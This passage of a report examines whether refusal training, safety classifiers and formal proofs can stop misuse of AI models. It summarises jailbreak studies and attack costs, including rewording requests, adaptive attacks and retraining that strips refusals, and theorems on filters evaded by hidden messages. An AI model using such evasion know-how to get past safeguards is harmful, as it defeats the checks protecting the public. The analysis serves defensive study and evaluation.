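The problem is worse for skills than for facts, because someone who can read code and reason about it may find a flaw that no document describes. Most of the evidence for unlearning concerns factual questions, especially about biology. Deeb and Roger say their test does not extend to capabilities such as coding, because practice at some coding tasks helps with others. Łucki and colleagues concentrated on biology because the difference between the original and unlearned models was much smaller in cybersecurity. A developer might have to remove much of a model's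 ability to understand software to make it incapable of cyberattacks, and programmers and security teams need that ability too.

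## Whether refusal training and safety filters withstand attackers

A developer that cannot remove a dangerous capability without ruining useful ones has to keep attackers from using it. The main safeguards are refusal training and safety classifiers. By the end of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. But the effort this took varied enormously between systems, and a bounded claim depends on that effort.

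### How refusal training works

Refusal training usually comes after a model's main training. In a common method, people or another model rate sample answers, and a program adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more probable. If the ratings favour refusing to explain how to make nerve gas, the model learns to refuse. The program typically maximises:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

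Here r(x, y) is the rating of answer y to request x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the same model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's answers have drifted from π₀'s, and β sets how large the penalty for drifting is.

This formula does not reward the model for losing knowledge. The ratings depend only on what the model writes, and the penalty favours small changes to a model that could already explain the recipe. Consistent with this, Łucki and colleagues found that retraining on ten texts undid most of the effect of refusal training. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly concludes that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models.

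An attacker who gets past the refusals may be able to use the model's full ability. AISI's universal jailbreaks extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Earlier research found that jailbroken answers were worse than normal ones, a loss called the "jailbreak tax", but *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work in which this loss disappears as models become more capable.

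Refusal training covers far fewer kinds of text than the main training, so a model may understand a request that it has never learned to refuse. Researchers call this mismatched generalisation. A related problem, competing objectives, is that developers also train the model to be helpful, which conflicts with refusing some requests.

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, measured how much refusals depend on familiar wording. They took harmful requests from a standard safety test, used a model to reword them in unfamiliar styles, and sent both versions to 31 models as single messages. The original requests drew harmful answers 3.84% of the time, and the reworded ones about 55%. Anthropic's models gave harmful answers to 17% of the reworded requests, while several other developers' models did so for more than 65%. The judges counted any answer that engaged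 with a request and offered advice as harmful, so some of these answers may have been of little use to an attacker. But the rate was just as high for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as for other subjects.

Some developers now train models to reason about their rules before answering. AISI lists this as one reason some systems have become harder to jailbreak.

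### How classifiers add layers

Developers train a safety classifier on examples of harmful and harmless text. The classifier scores each new request or answer, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold. Developers also use activation classifiers, which examine a model's internal activity while it generates an answer.

Timm and colleagues point out that attackers can often get past text filters by wording requests indirectly or spreading their intent over a conversation. They consider activation classifiers harder to evade in many cases, because these classifiers use the model's own representation of what it is writing. OpenAI added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

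A small classifier may also fail to understand something that the larger model understands, so AISI warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack unless its developer also improves the defences. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Developers' effort in building and testing safeguards seemed to matter much more.

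Layers of defense rarely fail independently, since a text that confuses one may confuse another. If they did, three layers that each missed 10% of attacks would together miss only one in a thousand. An attacker can also keep looking for a text that gets past them all. Developers therefore add measures that do not depend on judging a single exchange correctly. Anthropic uses access controls and reviews traffic afterwards, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk.

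### The safety margin

Cybersecurity is hard to filter because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 divide requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing working exploits, which professionals also need. Anthropic blocks these until it can better verify who is asking.
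- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these but blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws, which the classifiers should allow.

The safety margin is the set of harmless or low-risk requests that a developer blocks because they resemble dangerous ones. A developer can widen it by lowering the score at which the classifier blocks a request. The classifier then blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The following example uses invented figures for a service that receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful.

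| Margin | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95% | 0.5% | 50 | 50,000 |
| Wide | 99% | 5% | 10 | 500,000 |

The wide margin blocks 40 more harmful requests a day, but also 450,000 more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are so rare, about 998 of every 1,000 blocked requests are harmless. The example also overstates how well both settings work, because it assumes the classifier misses a fixed share of harmful requests, whereas an attacker who finds wording that gets through will use it again.

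Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than its earlier models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi estimated that about 5% of ordinary requests triggered its safeguards. This inconvenienced users less than the figure suggests, because the system passed sensitive requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, as CyberScoop reported.

Better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error at once. Anthropic widened the margin again for Fable 5.1, which is more capable at cyber tasks, yet reported fewer false alarms than for Fable 5 at launch. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. But the developer still has to choose a threshold for any given classifier.

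### Attackers who adapt

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, refusal training was the main defence, and it was weak. CNAS describes an early jailbreak that users could add to almost any request, whether about cyberattacks, weapons or prohibited sexual content.

Developers and academics then proposed many defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 12 of them. Attacks had almost never succeeded against most of these in the original tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had mainly shown that the defences stopped attacks that predated them.

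Anthropic meanwhile tried a stronger combination of classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Sharma, Tong and colleagues listed permitted and prohibited kinds of content, used a model to generate examples of each, and trained input and output classifiers on them. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, but it blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by about 24%. Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration of the system for a week in February 2025. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

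In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to one that uses more, which judges each answer in the context of the conversation. This system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and withstood 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak. CNAS calls this a first for Anthropic's defences. The result is strong evidence that attacks had become harder. But testers had spent longer, 3,000 hours, on the early version of the previous system in 2025, before members of the public broke its later version.

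### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long its experts need to develop a universal jailbreak, which allows a rough comparison over time. It compared two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. Its tester broke the older system in ten minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method.

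Other harms were much less well protected. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers had concentrated on biology, and AISI suggests that requests for biological misuse may be easier to block because fewer of them have a legitimate purpose. Davies also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

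In February 2026, AISI developed an automated method for finding jailbreaks in models that an attacker can reach only through their public interface. CNAS describes it as the strongest approach so far and expects it to make jailbreaks easier to find. Two months later, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

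OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced AI chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That would cost around $1 million at a rental price of one or two dollars per chip-hour. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's system card, AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

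The evidence on Fable 5 is more mixed. Before its launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that neither internal nor external testers had found a universal jailbreak. It did not say in the announcement whether they had found partial ones. CNAS notes that Anthropic's documentation describes a jailbreak that AISI took hours to develop for single exchanges and days to extend to longer tasks. Both accounts can be true if the jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

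Six hours for cyberattacks in 2026 is far more than the ten minutes Davies gave in 2025 for harms other than biological misuse. The comparison is loose because the requests and systems differed and AISI's methods had improved, but it suggests that strong safeguards had spread beyond biology.

The time AISI's testers needed also differs from what an ordinary attacker would need. For work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, model versions without certain guardrails, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so testers could examine others separately. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts.

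### The price of breaking four models

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimated the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. Timm and colleagues there published a comparison of four leading models in July 2026. They assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

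The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Timm and colleagues called a combination universal if it obtained substantial help with at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one field. Clymer and colleagues set a stricter requirement, defining a universal jailbreak as one that works on any question. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per field and continued only with those that succeeded on at least half.

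| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Each of the two lower figures is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Where the researchers found none, they calculated a statistical lower bound on what an attacker would probably have to spend to find one, if one existed. This bound depends partly on how much testing they did. If they had tried ten times as many combinations without success, it would have been about ten times higher, but the models would have been no safer.

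Even for the weaker models, the price depends heavily on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $24 for cyber requests to Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and needs only one jailbreak, but wants to be sure it works reliably. This attacker would pay $206, or $954 without a cheap first screening. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

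The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a model that is weak overall may still be well defended in one field. Ten of the expert's choices were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields.

All these attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. None of the 1,500 combinations produced a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI had broken an earlier configuration of it in six hours. At $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's work would cost $1,200, about 9% of the $14,000 bound. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports that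 GPT-5.6 Sol also had a universal jailbreak, which obtained help with cyberattacks.

The automated judges missed about 24% of the successful answers that human reviewers identified, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher than reported. The researchers also checked only whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct.

### Success rates against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

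Another measure is the share of harmful requests that an automated attacker can get a model to answer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826 requests on subjects ranging from fraud to child safety. An open-weight model without safeguards generated the attacks. The study covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June 2026 and later added Fable 5.1.

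| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive message per request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Best adaptive attack | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Last two combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded about 50 times as often as fixed attacks against Opus 4.8, and more than 100 times as often against Fable 5. The adaptive attacks rarely needed many steps, and more than half of the successful ones against each Fable model succeeded at the first step.

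Fable 5 resisted adaptive attacks better than Opus 4.8 mainly because it more often gave no reply at all. It replied to 56% of the attempts in the combined comparison, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91%. Among adaptive attempts that received a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. For a claim about the whole system, an empty reply protects people as well as a refusal does, but Fable 5 could lose much of this advantage if attackers found a way to get replies more often.

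Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 overall, but a different model generated the attacks against it, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In cybersecurity, however, both Fable models resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8. The combined attack success rate was 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1. These rates would matter more than the overall average in a safety case about cyberattacks.

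The absolute percentages depend on the judges. Franco counted an attack as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. For Opus 4.8, the combined rate would have been 10.39% if one judge were enough and 1.37% if all five were required. The original version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority of three judges and put the best attack on Opus 4.8 at about 11% instead of 8.5%. The study did not model all the filters and monitoring that surround these models in public products, which would lower the rates further.

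Developers' own tests suggest that newer models resist jailbreaks better. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. Refusals are only one layer of protection, backed by classifiers. If they were the only layer, an attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic claims only that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

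### What the cost of a jailbreak measures

None of these safeguards supports a claim that no attacker can obtain harmful help. Whether any future safeguard could is partly a mathematical question, but the record so far gives developers no reason to promise it. Developers can use the same results in a bounded claim, where it matters a great deal whether an attack takes ten minutes or several days.

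The cost of finding a jailbreak can be written, in simplified form, as:

C = k × m × n

Here k is the price of one attempt, m is the number of attempts needed to test one technique, and n is the number of techniques the attacker has to try to find one that works. If an attempt costs 5 cents, each technique needs 20 attempts, and the attacker has to try 200 techniques, the search costs $200. If the attacker then posts the working technique online, n falls to 1 for everyone else, and they can test it for $1.

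The published figures therefore mostly measure the cost of discovering an attack, which one person may pay and thousands may then benefit from. Timm and colleagues also assume an attacker who already has their tools, and leave out the labour of building them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices. A criminal might buy a jailbreak for much less than it cost to discover, or pay much more because it saves weeks of work.

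For the same reason, a developer should not enter six hours into the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues as the delay for each harmful request. An attacker with a universal jailbreak spends the six hours once and can then make further requests with almost no extra effort until the developer blocks the method. With a narrower jailbreak, the attacker has to search again for each new kind of request. The developer needs to know how long the search takes, how many requests the resulting jailbreak works on, and how many people are likely to obtain it.

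The cost of an attack can also fall even if nobody publishes a jailbreak. A better automated attack method may reduce n for many models at once, as AISI's February 2026 method may have done. An update can also weaken a safeguard, and a configuration error can leave a tested safeguard switched off. A cost figure therefore applies only to one version of a system and the attacks known at the time.

The danger of a jailbreak depends as much on how much it helps the attacker as on how difficult it is. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, the unrestricted counterpart of Fable 5, was far better than Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore help an attacker much more than an equally difficult jailbreak of Opus 4.8. But it adds little if it yields only what weaker models already provide. Anthropic concluded that this was true of a bypass of Fable 5 that outside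 researchers reported in June 2026.

Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks takes this into account. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and resembles CNAS's four questions, but a jailbreak that lets attackers do no more than their existing tools allow scores 0, whatever its other features. One example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been a severe failure then. It would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

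## What can be proved for and against perfect prevention

Attackers have beaten most of the safeguards developers have released, but this does not prove that every future safeguard will fail. Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI system cannot cause a particular harm. Others have tried to prove that no one can build a safeguard that stops every attack. Each proof applies only where its assumptions hold, which limits what a developer can claim from it.

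### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, because testers can always miss a failure that an attacker later finds. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

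Their programme, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

Let M be the system, X the set of inputs, W the set of ways the world might behave according to the world model, and S the set of acceptable outcomes. The strongest kind of guarantee is then:

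For every x in X and every w in W, the outcome of M(x) in w is in S.

This is an absolute claim, but it covers only the possibilities in W. The programme also allows a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which would support a bounded claim.

One of the simpler applications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification might be a list of forbidden sequences, and the verifier might prove that the control program always checks an order against the list before starting the machine. The proof would cover every possible order, including ones no tester would think of, but not a pathogen missing from the list or someone tampering with the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have already hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

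Errors in the world model can also accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps justifies a confidence of only:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. They also suggest that the model allow people to do anything within a stated set, instead of trying to predict exactly what they will do, so that the proof covers every choice in that set.

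Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second reply is weaker, because a proof of safety has to cover every plan an attacker might try, and the attacker needs only one that works.

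Perfect prevention is harder to prove for general-purpose chatbots. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a developer would need a formal definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice. If the developer used a simpler measure of harm, a capable system might satisfy it while still causing harm.

### What cheaper proofs leave unsolved

In 2024, the effort needed to write proofs was a major obstacle, since proving even simple properties of software could take a great deal of specialist work. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training AI to do this work. People would not have to understand the resulting proofs or trust the AI that wrote them, because a program of a few hundred lines can check each step. AI systems now write very large machine-checked proofs, so this part of the plan looks much more realistic. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global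 AI Safety Research Priorities* listed guaranteed safety by design as a research area, including methods for turning some of what a model has learned into verified code.

Choosing the right statement to prove is still difficult. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of safety rules from ordinary language into formal logic are usually grammatical but often have the wrong meaning. A developer could then correctly prove that a system follows a rule nobody intended. The only approach in the survey with demonstrated commercial use was runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as it works. Its guarantees cover only one step or a few steps ahead.

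*Containment Verification* (2026) describes how a developer can prove, without modelling the AI system, that a layer of software between an agent and the outside world blocks forbidden actions, whatever the agent attempts. This would be useful against an agent with bad intentions, because the proof does not depend on its motives. But the proof holds only if every effect the agent can have passes through the layer and the software that runs matches the formal description. The method also covers only rules that the developer can state in terms of types of action and their details. A rule against sending files outside a company fits this form, but a rule against harmful advice does not, because sending harmful text and sending harmless text are the same type of action. The paper also describes a case in which the automated checks pass even though nothing monitors the running system, because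 the checks do not detect that part of the safety rule is empty.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that Dalrymple and colleagues verify a system relative to a given world model and do not account for that model being wrong. This is partly unfair, since their proposal includes uncertainty about the model and monitoring for errors. The paper's stronger point is that if a system keeps learning, a proof about a fixed version of it does not guarantee that it will not later settle into harmful behaviour as it interacts with the world.

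*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that when a developer builds the world model with machine learning, somebody still has to test it against reality to find out whether it is accurate. Better theorem-proving does not solve this, because a proof cannot show that its own assumptions are true.

### Vassilev's theorem

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) may be the most direct argument against absolute claims about safeguards. In it, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concludes that no finite set of guardrails (filters, rules, monitoring and other measures that enforce a policy) can withstand every harmful prompt. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. NIST announced it in June as a mathematical proof that there will always be a way to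 make an AI system disregard its rules.

The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because a program can do little better than store them all. Write K(x) for the complexity of prompt x in bits. The argument then runs as follows:

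1. Take the set of prompts that a policy deems unacceptable and blocks. This set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Some blocked prompts must therefore have K(x) > n.
3. Suppose that a checker, which accepts only valid proofs of true statements, accepts a proof that K(x) > n for one of these prompts. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds such a pair, and then outputs the prompt.
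4. This program has a fixed part plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If n is a million, storing it takes only 20 bits. For large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. The program therefore outputs x although it has fewer than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n. The checker cannot have accepted such a proof.

So for large n, some blocked prompts satisfy "K(x) > n", but the checker can never confirm that they do. This is essentially a theorem Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, applied to prompts. Vassilev infers from this that some harmful prompts will evade any policy.

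### Why the conclusion about jailbreaks does not follow

The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and a filter never needs to determine a prompt's complexity to block it. The proof also takes its prompts from a set that Vassilev defines as those the policy blocks, so it does not produce a prompt that gets through.

Vassilev's theorem does not imply that every policy can be evaded. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" and allows all others. A one-line program can enforce this policy perfectly. The theorem still applies, because the forbidden prompts include "bomb" followed by any amount of random text, and many of these have a complexity that no checker can prove. The program blocks them all anyway.

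A real policy concerns meaning rather than a single word, and is much harder to enforce. But the proof does not use this difference. It assumes that the difficult part is already solved, because the program in step 3 needs a reliable way to go through the unacceptable prompts. A developer who could identify those prompts could use the same method as a filter.

Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones would in principle be a perfect filter, although it would be far too long to write. In one of the two cases in this version's proof, no blocked prompt has complexity above n, so the statement about complexity is false. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, but the theorem requires a statement that is true and unprovable.

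Nobody seems to have published a detailed rebuttal, and Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) builds on the argument. Hasan proves that for large n, no reliable verifier can prove the combined statement "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n". He then concludes that no verifier can certify all complex cases that comply. This conclusion leaves out the K(x) > n part of the statement, and a verifier may be able to prove compliance without proving anything about complexity. For example, it can check that a car's planned stopping distance is below 50 metres by comparing two numbers, however complicated the rest of the sensor data is.

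Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is a sensible idea, but the program that checks these proofs is a fixed verifier, so if his conclusion were correct, it would apply to that program too.

Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly. The ambiguity of language and the record of successful attacks are enough to support this advice without the theorem, though they do not prove that a better safeguard is impossible.

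### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result that does concern harmful behaviour. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P is the probability the model gives to each possible text, P₋ and P₊ are the corresponding probabilities for the two parts, and α is the initial weight of the ill-behaved part. Training can make α very small. But a prompt changes the weights, because text that is more typical of one part makes that part more influential in what follows. If each sentence of a prompt favours the ill-behaved part by an average factor of about e^β, its influence grows exponentially with the length of the prompt. A prompt of the following number of sentences is then enough to make the whole model behave almost as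 badly as its ill-behaved part:

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

Here ε is the remaining difference in average behaviour, on a scale from −1 to +1. Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/α) might lie between 18 and 30 for models in the LLaMA family, and β between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 20 and β is 5, the ill-behaved part starts with a weight of about one in 500 million, and just over five sentences are enough when ε is 0.01. Making the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences.

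The theorem requires, among other things, that the ill-behaved part remain ill-behaved after every prompt and remain distinguishable from the other part. Real models may not divide so neatly. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the parts of a real model, so they trained a separate model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. They tested traits such as disagreeableness rather than help with weapons. The well-behaved model, Llama 2 13B chat, deteriorated after roughly the number of sentences the theory predicted.

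The result is therefore a good reason to doubt claims that refusal training alone makes a harmful answer impossible. It does not apply if α is zero, meaning the developer has removed the ill-behaved part altogether. It also does not cover a separate classifier that blocks the answer after the model produces it.

### Filters that have less computing power than the model

The main theorem of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concerns a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. Developers usually want such a filter because a slow one would greatly increase the computation needed for every answer.

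The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are coded messages that take a fixed amount of computing to read. In the standard version, the reader has to calculate:

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

The puzzle is to start with a number r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Adding more computers does not help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The writer of the message can find the answer quickly because they know the two prime numbers whose product is n. If t is large enough, the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not.

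Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure. It also requires the filter to accept most innocent prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

The theorem shows only that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived, because it is designed to detect and follow hidden messages, but they argue that vulnerabilities that seem contrived can become real. They cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in which thieves took more than $60 million. This is a fair reason not to assume that a filter will work on every model, but it is not evidence that a particular filter fails on a particular model.

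A second theorem covers filters that check answers, including filters that run longer than the model. It relies on an artificial definition of harm, in which an answer is harmful because it contains a hidden message that no efficient filter can detect. Most requests for dangerous help are different, because the answer helps the attacker only if a person can read and follow it.

Neither theorem rules out a safeguard that examines the model's internal activity, as the activation classifiers in some current products do. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot be enough and that judgement has to be part of the model. They apply this to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind guaranteed safe AI, to use a trustworthy AI system as a guardrail for a less trustworthy one. A weaker guardrail could miss harmful prompts, and they ask why anyone would need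 the untrusted system if the guardrail were equally capable.

### Programs that no rulebook can certify

AI agents write and run programs, so a developer might want a gatekeeper that allows only safe ones. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a limit on such gatekeepers that applies even when the only rule is never to perform one forbidden operation. A gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it breaks the rule. But a program that hasn't broken the rule after a million steps might still break it at the next one.

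One of Pérez-Acle's examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program checks the even numbers one after another and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds an exception, so it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. He describes the conjecture as an open problem, and the gatekeeper would have to settle it to certify this short program.

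The general proof does not depend on an unsolved problem. Suppose a rulebook for certifying programs as safe is never wrong, and a program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and perform the operation, so the rulebook would be wrong. The rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the search never ends and the program is safe. Every reliable rulebook thus fails to certify at least one safe program, and Pérez-Acle shows that this program needs to be only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program.

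A time limit removes this obstacle, because the gatekeeper can run each program in isolation until the limit and see what happens. But this takes time, and Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program.

The theorem does not apply directly to a chatbot's answer, which has a limited length and always ends. It concerns a precisely defined operation, whereas harm is much harder to define. It also does not mean that ordinary programs are difficult to check. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, running each for 128 steps caught every known violation. Most of the difficult programs are ones that someone has written to defeat the checker, as an attacker would.

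Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no method can certify all highly general AI systems without errors, omissions or impractical running times. He accepts that a developer may be able to verify one fixed system, but says the result does not automatically carry over if the system rewrites itself. Yao (2025) goes further in *The Alignment Trap* and calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible. But his result about the difficulty of verification concerns the worst cases and does not rule out a proof for a particular system.

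### The price of certainty

A filter that blocks every prompt is finite, simple and impossible to jailbreak. NIST's statement that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all harmful prompts is therefore false unless the guardrails must also let useful requests through. Ball and colleagues state this condition. Pérez-Acle's theorem has a similar condition, because without it a gatekeeper could reject every program and so never allow an unsafe one. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues does not apply to a model that gives the same refusal to every request, because such a model has no ill-behaved part.

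A less extreme filter would allow only what it can certify as safe. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the filter can certify 600 of the harmless ones.

| Filter | Harmful requests allowed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 990 |
| Allows only what it can certify | 0 | 390 |

The last filter lets no harm through if its certificates are correct. A classifier's safety margin gives a weaker guarantee, since widening it reduces the number of harmful requests that get through but does not rule them out. However, the filter also refuses 39% of the harmless requests. Better rules might certify more of them, but where Pérez-Acle's theorem applies, no rulebook can certify every safe case and make no errors.

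Pérez-Acle expresses what a gatekeeper can achieve as:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Perfect prevention requires a gatekeeper to allow only what is safe. This is easy if the set of things it must allow is small and simple, but may be impossible if it must allow everything safe. For example, the eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to the core of an operating system, accepts only programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. Programmers can often rewrite a rejected program in a form that the verifier accepts.

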